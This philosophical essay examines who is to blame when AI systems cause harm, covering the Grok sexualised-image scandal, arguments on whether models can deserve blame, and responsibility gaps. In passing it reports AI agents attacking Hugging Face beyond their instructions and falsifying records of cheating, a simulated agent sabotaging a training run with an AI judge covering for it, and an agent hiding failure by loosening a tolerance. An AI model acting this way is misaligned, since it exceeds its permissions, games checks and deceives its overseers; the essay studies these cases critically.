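Pitt's demand to be shown the value is also easier to meet with a model than with a bridge, because anyone can send a model the same request a thousand times and count the refusals. This works even though nobody can point to one of the model's billions of numbers and call it sexist. When Reuters asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualised pictures of real people, it sometimes declined, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases, once because the person had not given "explicit consent". Grok could therefore refuse for the right reason, but did not do so reliably.

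A bad tendency of this kind is a property of the technology and usually also a result of the developer's choices. Miller's example of early colour film helps separate the property from the choices. The film rendered light skin well and dark skin badly, and the standard card for calibrating prints showed a white woman. Like the cracked bridge, the film was a bad product whether or not its makers deserved blame.

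A developer may be blameless for a tendency that surprised it, but once tests or complaints have revealed the tendency, continuing to offer the model unchanged is a decision. A developer can also make a tendency worse. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarises a proposed class action alleging that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train it further. It would be absurd to call the result a neutral tool if the allegation, so far unproven, is true.

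Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model, run it in private and retrain it. The developer then can't see what people ask for, suspend their accounts or take the model back, and a user with some skill may be able to retrain the model to stop refusing requests. This makes it easier to defend the developer over a particular misuse. Someone who retrains an open model to make fake nude images of real people has in effect built a new tool, and deserves blame for building it as well as for using it.

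But the developer, like the driver with epilepsy, chose to give up control, and it knew that it couldn't get it back. With open weights, where no filter will stand between the model and its users, it is therefore more important to take care before release, by keeping sexual images of children out of the training data and testing how easily a stranger can undo the safeguards. Open release has real benefits, because outside researchers can inspect the model and people can use it without depending on one company. Those benefits may justify the risk, but a developer who appeals to them is defending a choice rather than claiming to be neutral.

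### When misuse is a good defence

According to the moral argument from misuse, an adult who knowingly and freely chooses to hurt someone takes on the blame, and the company behind his tool should not have to answer for his character. This argument does not depend on the tool being neutral. Courts have a version of this defence with its own rules, but companies rely on the moral version when they speak to the public.

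Sometimes only the user can be blamed. Suppose a man convinces a pharmacy chain's chatbot, with plausible details, that he is a nurse checking a patient's prescriptions, and uses the answer to poison his wife. A pharmacist on the telephone might have been fooled too, and the chain had good reason to answer nurses. Or suppose burglars use a method no tester had thought of to work out from the chatbot's replies when the shop is empty. The chain lacked the knowledge that blame requires, at least until it heard about the first burglary.

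The neutral-tool defence is much weaker when the company could foresee the misuse, and a company with millions of users can be nearly certain that some of them will try the obvious kinds of misuse.

Foreseeability can't be enough by itself, however, or every maker of kitchen knives would be to blame for stabbings. A knife that can't cut a person can't cut meat either, but an image editor that blocks requests to undress strangers can still remove a lamp-post from a holiday photograph. Where a cheap precaution would have prevented much of the harm and interfered with few legitimate uses, the company has to explain why it didn't take it.

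Vulnerable users are a different problem, because the argument assumes a user who understands the risk and chooses freely. A child or someone in a mental health crisis may not. The woman who asked the pharmacy's chatbot about ibuprofen wasn't misusing it, since the chain had invited her to use it that way. A company can't easily call a use of its product misuse if it invited that use, and this includes harmful uses that its advertising or design encourages.

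Even when the user is fully to blame, the company may be too, like whoever left Shea-Blymyer's student alone for the weekend.

### The images made with Grok

In December 2025 xAI gave every Grok user tools for generating and editing images. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, and people began replying to photographs of women with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly. Christopher reports in *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* that Grok also complied when the photograph showed a minor, although xAI's acceptable use policy forbade this.

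The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) uses the Center's research to put the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

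The users who typed these requests did wrong, and most of them must have known that the woman in the picture had not agreed. X focused on these users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

The company has kept to that position. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards and produce child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, has now filed at least three such suits. It calls the material "abhorrent", wants people who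 try to make it to be prosecuted, and says it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics".

Virginia and Oregon, which sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, give nearly the opposite account. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), Virginia alleges that xAI deliberately removed safeguards that were standard in the industry and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, to win users for a lagging product. Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age.

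If xAI's claims about the South Carolina man are accurate, the misuse defence fits his case well. But the defence still depends on how good the safeguards were, and Virginia alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around them while the companies were slow to respond. If so, the companies could soon have foreseen this kind of misuse.

The defence fits the flood of images in December and January much less well. A user who writes "Put her in a bikini" under a woman's photograph deceives nobody, because both the request and its target are clear. Virginia says that most major developers had already built their products to refuse such images, so the risk was familiar in the industry.

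By early January the abuse was also visible to anyone who opened X. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) quotes a WIRED count of at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. It adds that Musk was reposting people's Grok creations, including a joke in which someone had Grok put clothes on a woman. The joke makes sense only to someone who knows that other users were having Grok undress women.

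In xAI's favour, adults may have a legitimate interest in erotic pictures of invented people, and chatbots that refuse too much are irritating and sometimes useless. This gives "spicy mode" a possible justification other than humiliating anyone, so it might pass Miller's test. But most of the harm came from using such a tool on photographs of real people who had not consented, and a company can forbid that use while allowing the rest.

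Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced restrictions of this kind on 14 January. The company was able to announce them within weeks, which suggests that it could have had them ready at launch. It had earlier responded by limiting image generation to paying users, which Virginia says "simply made that generation profitable". The state also alleges that the January announcements were misleading, because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

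Both the users and the company therefore deserve blame, though for different things. Each user is to blame for what he did to a particular woman. The company is to blame for offering millions of people an easy, public way to do it, which it could expect to raise the number of victims. Its terms of service do little to excuse it, because they may settle matters between xAI and its users, but the women in the photographs had not agreed to any such terms. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) addresses the company's role, namely whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its network.

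### Why "Grok apologised" drew criticism

On 28 December Grok posted a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing. When a user then asked it for an apology, it produced one that expressed deep regret for "a failure in safeguards" and gave an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* put the apology in its headline, though the article mentioned the user's request. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists similar wording from Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC. CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue.

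xAI had said nothing of the sort. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted on 2 January that the company had been silent for days, and journalists who wrote to it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Another user had meanwhile asked Grok for a "defiant non-apology" and got that too, as *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* points out. The remorse and the defiance both came from what people had typed. Neither was evidence of what had gone wrong inside the company or of what it meant to do next, yet some reports suggested that repairs were under way when nobody at X or xAI had confirmed any.

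The critics' main complaint was that these headlines made it look as if someone had taken responsibility. Blaming the user and quoting the chatbot's regrets both leave out the company. However much blame xAI deserved, it owed the public an explanation of how its product came to make such a picture, and only its staff could have given one.

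## Whether an AI model can itself be blamed

Grok's apology was not evidence of who was guilty, so it leaves open whether a model could ever deserve blame. Discussions of this question tend to treat three separate claims as one: that a model is an agent, that it is blameworthy, and that blaming it would excuse the company. A person can believe that a model is an agent without believing that it is blameworthy, or believe both without excusing the company.

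Agency is the easiest condition for blame to grant. The philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can pursue those goals based on its representations. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) adopts this definition and assumes that many existing AI systems meet it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face look like good candidates, since they inferred where the answers might be and went to get them. But toddlers and many animals meet the definition too, and few people think that settles whether a toddler can be blameworthy. Even if Patel was right to attribute motives to OpenAI's agents, he showed at most that they had agency.

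### Intentions and freedom

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson took from traditional moral philosophy five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action, and so as something to praise or blame. An agent must have the right mental states, including an "intending to act"; the agent must do something outwardly; the mental states must cause that behaviour; the behaviour must have an effect; and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four. For example, a program's internal states can cause it to switch off a life-support machine, which harms the patient.

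Johnson thinks computers lack mental states, above all the intention to act, which she traces to freedom. She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs about Mary, the same desire to stop her doing something terrible and a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Only John formed an intention to act, and Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom to choose.

Some computer programs are also unpredictable, and Johnson considers whether that could amount to freedom. She replies that "we have no way of knowing" whether it resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This seems a good reason to be unsure, but she draws the much stronger conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents on their own. Many philosophers also believe that blame makes sense even if everything people do has prior causes. If they are right, John doesn't need Johnson's rather mysterious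 freedom to be guilty, and it would be unfair to demand it of a machine. Unpredictability is irrelevant to blame in any case. A chatbot's answers vary partly because its software picks words with some randomness, and randomness doesn't make anyone more to blame for an act.

Johnson's account of who acts when a machine does harm is more convincing. She argues that computers are not neutral, because designers build them to behave in certain ways when users set them off. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but the mine did what they had set it up to do. Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways of doing so as it goes. Its makers may no longer know how it works, but to Johnson that only means they are "engaging in risky behavior". That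 is also a fair description of OpenAI's tests, whatever one thinks of the agents.

### Whether moral understanding needs feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a being without consciousness could not be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and Véliz thinks algorithms are something like zombies. To deserve blame, a being must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires valuing something, and it can't value anything if it has never felt anything. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because aching arms mean nothing to it. Véliz allows that people can sympathise with experiences they haven't had. A man can want to relieve a woman's labour pains, provided he knows what some pain is like.

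In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies by taking the abilities that moral agency requires one at a time and asking which of them need consciousness. Beliefs don't seem to. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either. The concept of pain is harder, since part of it is knowing how pain feels. Semler answers that one can grasp much of the concept without feeling pain, including that those in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what they do. This would be enough to know one's obligations.

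Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. Suppose a zombie hurts someone, explains correctly why that was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to excuse the zombie just because it doesn't know what being hurt is like.

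Semler also points out that people know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they can't imagine an octopus's pain. This is less persuasive, because those people have felt pain of their own, which is all Véliz requires. Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the possibility is partly speculative. Psychopaths are the nearest real evidence. Véliz says they can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. Semler replies that they may be bad moral agents, or that defects in their self-control may explain their conduct instead.

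The premise that blame requires consciousness therefore remains plausible but unproven. If it is true, whether a model can deserve blame depends on whether it is conscious, and there is no agreed way to find out. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel. That is reasonable, but it justifies only a presumption against blaming models.

### Models that give reasons

Several of Véliz's supporting claims fit the algorithms of a few years ago better than they fit current models. She writes that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. Her example is software that finds customers for poor-quality, expensive American colleges by looking for people in poor districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. She says the software can't quit or wonder whether what it is doing is wrong.

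Language models do change their answers when a user gives them a reason, and some of OpenAI's agents called the July attack unethical and declined to join it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewing the record shared the objection and chose not to report the sabotage. Véliz could still say that these models feel nothing and so don't really object to anything, but her argument would then rest only on their lack of consciousness, and no longer on claims about what machines can't do.

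She also doubts that anyone could write morality down as rules. A robot programmed not to make people cry won't vaccinate children, and if the programmer adds an exception for vaccines, the robot will eventually make another mistake. Some developers now train models on written principles, but the models have also learned how people apply such principles from an enormous amount of text, and they handle the vaccination case correctly. The same difficulty arises in training, where the developer has to reward something measurable and may reward cheating by mistake, as OpenAI did.

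Another traditional premise is that a responsible being can justify what it did. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a 2022 paper, a machine asked why it did something could at best describe the causes. Today's models, by contrast, readily produce justifications, but these may have little to do with what caused the output. Grok, for example, produced both an apology and a "defiant non-apology" for the same picture.

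The reasons a model writes down before it acts are better evidence. One of the July agents noted that Hugging Face was outside its instructions and attacked anyway. If an employee had written that note, most people would say that he knew the rule and broke it. The note supports the same conclusion about a model, but less strongly, because a model's written reasoning may not fully record what led to the action.

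Semler also requires an agent to act differently when the moral reasons differ. Models do this inconsistently. One Anthropic model stopped when it concluded that its target was a real company, while Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion and carried on. The pharmacy's chatbot acts differently even when the reasons are the same, warning one customer about ibuprofen and reassuring another who phrased the same question differently. People are inconsistent too, but a shop assistant who did this would seem not to have understood that the combination was dangerous.

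Models' correction of their own mistakes has the same weakness as evidence. A chatbot that withdraws a bad answer when challenged may be responding to the reason given, or only to the fact that somebody objected. One way to tell is to challenge a correct answer and see whether the chatbot withdraws that too. All this evidence makes it hard to dismiss the best current models as merely following instructions, but it does not show that they understand why the harm they do is wrong.

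### Nothing to lose

Another argument against blaming models is that they can't suffer any penalty. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because only a being that values freedom can lose anything by it. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a version that takes no position on consciousness. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would hide that the physics had gone wrong. A scientist tempted to do this knows it could damage her career, and that restrains her beforehand. The agent may predict every consequence just as well, but the consequences all fall on the people and institutions around it. If engineers later retrain the model or shut it down, DeBardeleben calls that feedback, not accountability.

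This is a strong argument against relying on blame to control how AI systems behave, but it has little bearing on whether a model deserves blame. Being open to punishment is neither necessary nor sufficient for deserving blame. A dying man who poisons his neighbour is still a murderer even if he dies before any court can punish him, and a dog can learn to fear a scolding without being guilty of anything.

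DeBardeleben accepts that a model could in principle be built to have something to lose, such as a reputation or its own continued operation, but warns that it might then resist being shut down or hide its defects. The agents in OpenAI's tests already tried to falsify records of their cheating when only a score was at stake. He would rather have someone other than the acting model approve its riskier actions, keep records of what it does and make sure people can undo it. He considers the question of whether a system can be blamed "a distraction" for most uses of AI.

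### Moral agents without minds

Some philosophers would drop the requirement of a mind. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that an artificial system can be a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, can adapt its behavior, and does things that cause moral good or evil. They would call such an agent good if all its actions stay within a certain threshold and evil if any of them cross it. They call this approach "mind-less morality".

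Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, which makes their view less radical than it sounds. For them, an agent is accountable for a harm if it was the source of it, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. A model could therefore be an evil agent in their sense and deserve no blame. Véliz objects that tornadoes also move without human help, and that calling something a moral agent means that others can hold it responsible. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "moral agent". Floridi and Sanders's moral agent is close to Brey's "moral factor", which can do harm without being to blame. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, requires more, including that people can explain the robot's behaviour only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm.

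List keeps the ordinary standards and argues that a machine could meet them, using group agents such as companies as his model. If a company can form judgements and act on them without having a brain, he sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should rule out moral agency, or the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. He allows that existing AI systems may fall short, and suggests that future ones could have assets or insurance to compensate victims. However, Semler notes that a company has conscious people in it. Its directors can feel ashamed of what it did, even if the company itself can't. The example of companies therefore doesn't show that something with no consciousness anywhere in it could be a moral agent.

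Other proposals divide responsibility between people and machines. The philosopher Hyungrae Noh of Pusan National University accepts that AI systems form no intentions and don't understand the moral meaning of what they do. But he proposes that programmers, users and "AI agents themselves" share a duty to deal with harm that nobody foresaw, according to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* adds that this duty includes monitoring harmful systems, modifying them and, if necessary, disconnecting or deleting them. A 2025 talk announced by MLAG, a philosophy group at the University of Porto, proposes dividing responsibility by causal contribution, regardless of the contributors' mental states.

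Contributing to harm isn't enough to deserve blame. The landmine contributed to harm, and so did the visitor who broke the Ming vase, but neither is to blame. Noh's version is more sensible because it concerns putting things right rather than guilt. But a system can't neglect a duty it can't understand. The useful part of the proposal is its advice to developers, who can build systems that report their own faults and are easy to switch off.

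Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that it is a mistake to look for a fact about what AI systems really are. In their view, a community could decide to treat some of them as culpable because doing so is useful, much as maritime law lets a court proceed against a ship. This may be good policy, but it would not show that the AI did wrong, just as nobody thinks the ship did.

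Leibo and colleagues restrict the idea to agents that persist, remember and have a stable identity. This restriction reveals a problem with blaming "the model". In the July test, some agents joined the attack and others refused, but DeBardeleben names only two models behind all of them. Blaming a model for what the attackers did quite possibly means blaming it for something that other copies of it, running at the same time, would not do. Blaming the individual agent avoids this problem, but that agent may have ceased to exist when the test ended.

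### What blaming a model could achieve

Even if no model is blameworthy, blaming one might do some good. Altehenger and Menges examine the purposes of blame, using the word broadly to cover both open anger and calmly unfriending someone online. They set retribution aside because they doubt that making the guilty suffer is good in itself, and they can't see how disapproval would hurt a system that feels nothing. For the same reason, they think the usual objection that blaming the innocent is unfair hardly applies to AI.

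Other purposes of blame don't depend on the target. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who blames the car is protesting that her life matters. She is also showing bystanders what she values, and perhaps starting an argument about how such cars should drive. None of this requires the car to understand her. People likewise have good reasons to condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and still do.

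This is true, but the pedestrian could achieve all of it by blaming the manufacturer, which decided how the car would be trained and can be held accountable. Altehenger and Menges agree that it is sometimes right to blame only the designer or the company. Their best example of when to blame the machine is one where the culprit can't be reached and somebody needs support immediately. If a robot waiter kept serving white customers first, another diner might reasonably say aloud that its behaviour was disgraceful, without waiting to find out who had trained it.

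Blame can also change a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine that Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, gets careless about the staff plan and his employer gives the job to someone else. They then imagine an AI system in his place that starts to neglect the staff plan because it is busy looking for bargains online. The household stops relying on it and orders another. Altehenger and Menges count both responses as blame. But the household would also replace an oven that burned the dinner, so its response to the AI system looks more like judging a product to be bad.

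One purpose of blame is to change how its target behaves. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways this could work with AI. A supervisor could review people's complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. They add that a well-made machine would not suffer from weakness of will, as people do, or respond to criticism by blaming somebody else.

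Retraining is probably not a response to blame in the full sense. When someone takes criticism to heart, she sees why she was wrong and behaves differently because of it. When a developer retrains a model after complaints, the developer is the one who has been persuaded. The model's behavior changes much as a bad-tempered man may become calmer after his doctor adjusts his medicine. The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, since parents also shape small children with disapproval that the children don't yet understand, though the parents expect them to understand it later.

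A more convincing sign would be a model that applied a criticism to cases the critic hadn't mentioned. Current chatbots can do something like this. If a chatbot is told that its advice about ibuprofen endangered a customer on warfarin, it may well go on to warn her about aspirin. But unless the product has some form of memory, the improvement ends with the conversation. Lasting change usually requires retraining the model or adding new software around it, and people at a company decide whether to pay for either. For now, blaming a model can improve it for other customers only if the complaint reaches those people.

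### The careless assistant

Véliz shares Killoran and Park's worry that blaming an AI system shields the people behind it. Wasserziehr agrees in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, and traces the danger to a habit of humanising AI that shows even in ordinary terms like "machine learning" and "hallucinating". They may be right about how people react, but that would not show that models are blameless, since a convenient scapegoat can also be guilty. A model's guilt, if it were real, would not excuse the company either.

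Suppose the pharmacy chain had hired a young assistant instead of renting a chatbot. The chain told her to be brief and reassuring, taught her nothing about combining drugs, and ignored the pharmacist who reported two of her mistakes. When the customer on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, the assistant realizes she doesn't know, but she can't be bothered to ask and says it will be fine. She is to blame for saying so, and the chain is also to blame for putting her behind the counter unprepared and leaving her there after the pharmacist's reports.

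Blaming an employee more does not leave less blame for her employer. Suppose a lazy employee of a careless chain gives a wrong answer about a medicine. If she had instead given it because she was having a stroke that nobody could have noticed, she would be blameless, but the chain would have been just as careless. If she had been just as lazy, but the chain had trained her, told her to pass every question about medicines to a pharmacist and checked that she did, the chain would have a good defence because it took care. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, where others have seen a shortage.

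If anything, comparing developers to employers understates developers' responsibility, because a developer can shape, test and alter a model more thoroughly than any employer can with a human assistant.

The closest thing a company could have to an excuse is that it reasonably trusted the model. Employers don't have to constantly supervise a qualified pharmacist with a clean record, and they may be blameless if she gives dangerous advice out of spite. A developer whose model had a conscience, and a long record of acting on it, might one day have a similar excuse. The developer in the pharmacy case did not, because it knew the model's error rate from its own tests. An employer can also trust a pharmacist partly because she could lose her licence. A pharmacy chain that replaces her with a model gives up that protection, so it needs to check the model's answers more carefully than it checked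 hers.

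## Whether self-directed AI leaves harm that nobody is to blame for

The developer in the pharmacy case had measured its model's errors and sold it anyway, so it was easy to find someone to blame. It is harder when everybody took care and the AI system still did something harmful that nobody expected. If the model can't deserve blame either, perhaps nobody does. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist.

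### A robot dog, a drone and the wish to punish

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. Someone who follows the manufacturer's instructions knows what the machine will do, so he controls it and takes on responsibility for the results. If he burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that experiments with its gait, finds that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop and the parents didn't ask for it. His argument is roughly this:

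1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which they lack if they can't predict what it will do.
2. Some machines learn while people are using them, and so change the rules by which they act.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict everything such a machine will do.
4. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it does.
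5. Nobody else had more control than they did.
6. So nobody is responsible for that harm.

Matthias thinks that giving up machines that learn is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap in responsibility they leave. A programmer can't remove this gap by being more careful. A lift that learns by trial and error, for example, has to try some bad options to find good ones.

Today's chatbots fit the second step less well than the robot dog does. Their networks usually stay the same between updates, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use. But customers can type so many things that no developer could try them all, and that supports the third step just as well as learning does.

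Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a drone that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The drone has not malfunctioned. It recognises that they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead:

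1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom one could justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unjust to hold the programmers responsible, unless they were negligent, because a truly autonomous weapon can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. It would be unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible, because his orders influence the weapon's choices but don't determine them.
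4. It makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least that somebody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that an army which doesn't do this treats them "like vermin". The army could rule that the officer is always responsible for what the drone does, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer. He also doesn't expect that requiring a person to approve every attack would help for long, because weapons that wait for approval will lose to weapons that don't. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the more immediate danger is that commanders will use autonomous weapons as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility to judge.

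Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame an officer for the harm a weapon does only if the weapon really chooses its own targets, and he admits that the nature of this freedom remains "somewhat mysterious". He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery. The officer knows that shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do.

Both arguments are about who is responsible, but victims may also want money, and that is easier to arrange. The law can order companies to pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, therefore concentrates on punishment:

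1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either the agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more things, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will increasingly want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
4. Often neither will deserve it.
5. When people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create such gaps.

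The fourth premise is plausible partly because Danaher sets a high standard for deserving punishment. The person must have intended the harm, or been reckless or grossly negligent; ordinary carelessness isn't enough. He also argues that when a large team builds a robot, any blame its members deserve will be slight compared with the harm.

Danaher's gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. He isn't saying that guilty people will escape. He worries that people might fill the gap by turning on a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. Manufacturers might even make robots look more human so that the robots attract the blame. One remedy would be to make executives answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this can also produce injustice, citing the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. An Allied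 court had him executed for his troops' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them.

### A line from a song

Suppose the pharmacy chain now rents a better model from a careful developer. The two companies test it on half a million questions and find that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the chain's own pharmacists. The developer clearly warns the chain that the model will still, very rarely, give a dangerous answer that nobody can predict.

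A man dictates a question about his blood-pressure tablets while the radio is on, and his phone includes a line from a song in the question. The chatbot tells him to take the whole week's tablets at once. He does, and suffers permanent kidney damage. When engineers investigate, they can reproduce the answer only with that exact wording, which no test would have included.

Matthias's argument implies that nobody is responsible. Sparrow was writing about war, but his comparison with artillery implies that the chain is responsible. The chain is in the officer's position, and the chatbot's answer is more like a stray shell than a drone's act of revenge. Danaher would expect the man to want someone punished, but would probably find nobody who deserves it.

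### Control over the decision to use it

Many critics argue that someone can be responsible for a particular act even if nobody controlled it. Some philosophers point out that an officer who can't control which target a drone will hit still controls whether there is any risk of it hitting the wrong one, because the drone flies only if he orders it to. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses its example of the driver with epilepsy to make a similar point about self-driving cars. Their owners can't know when or where an accident will happen, but they know what kinds of accident are possible.

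The chapter and Sparrow also draw opposite conclusions from the example of child soldiers. Sparrow thinks these children are independent enough that their commander doesn't control them, but too young to be responsible themselves, so there may be killings for which nobody is responsible. The chapter says that an officer who arms a child is responsible when the child kills civilians. The chapter's view is more believable, because few people would excuse the officer on the grounds that the child had disobeyed him. Sparrow could reply that the officer is guilty of arming the child but not of each killing that follows, though the officer would still be to blame for a serious wrong.

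In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) goes further and denies that technology creates such gaps at all. He therefore disagrees both with those who would ban the machines and with those who try to bridge the gap.

Matthias partly concedes the point about release in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible if it sells learning lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the main one for anyone deciding whom to blame. In another footnote he dismisses statistics, saying that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, that is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but a building's owner doesn't need a guarantee to decide whether to install the lift, only to know how often and how badly it goes wrong.

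The pharmacy chain likewise had no control over the answer about the tablets, but it did control whether customers would face the risk of such answers. That alone doesn't make it blameworthy. People are to blame for harm from a risk they took only if the risk was unreasonable, a condition missing from the chapter's claim that people who take a risk are responsible for it and become candidates for punishment if the harm occurs. Every driver knows that he might hit someone, and a careful driver who does so through bad luck is not to blame. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because her risk was unreasonable. Whether the chain is to blame therefore depends on whether using the chatbot was reasonable, given how rarely it failed, how bad the failures could be and what customers would have had instead.

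### Knowing that something will go wrong

Nobody knew what that line from a song would do, and the chain and the developer could also offer that as an excuse. But they knew there were failures of this kind that they hadn't found, because the developer had put that in writing. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what people know they don't know) and opaque ignorance (what they can't yet imagine). Companies know that chatbots make things up and do worse on inputs unlike their training data. The essay argues that they therefore have a duty to anticipate such failures and watch for them.

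A company can guard against failures it can't list in advance. An electrician who fits a fuse doesn't have to foresee which appliance will develop a fault. Similarly, the pharmacy's system could compare every dose in an answer with the maximum on the drug's label and block anything higher. This filter would have stopped the answer about the tablets whatever had caused it, so the harm was preventable even if no test could have predicted that answer. If the chain knew that unpredictable mistakes would happen and left out a cheap filter, it is to blame and there is no gap.

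Suppose the chain did install the filter, but it failed in a way that was just as hard to foresee. The chain had good reason to use the chatbot and had taken every reasonable precaution. Knowing in general that something might go wrong doesn't make it blameworthy, or every hospital would be to blame for every unforeseen complication. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The essay on black boxes, drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, says that the company still has duties to put things right quickly, tell people openly what happened, compensate victims fairly and make a repetition less likely. The chain would therefore be to blame for hiding the transcript from the injured man, even if it wasn't to blame for the chatbot's answer.

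So if there is a gap, it is much smaller than Matthias suggests. Companies that want to claim that nobody is to blame need to show that they took care. Showing that their AI acted by itself is not enough, and California no longer accepts that as a defence in court.

### One pair of hands

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is one of two older problems, depending on what sort of agency one thinks AI has. If the gap concerns individuals, it is the problem of many hands. Otherwise, people must accept that groups can be responsible as groups.

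This diagnosis fits many real disputes. At OpenAI, for instance, the knowledge that might have prevented the July break-in existed but was scattered. But *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that the problem of many hands arises when several people are to blame, whereas a responsibility gap would mean that nobody is.

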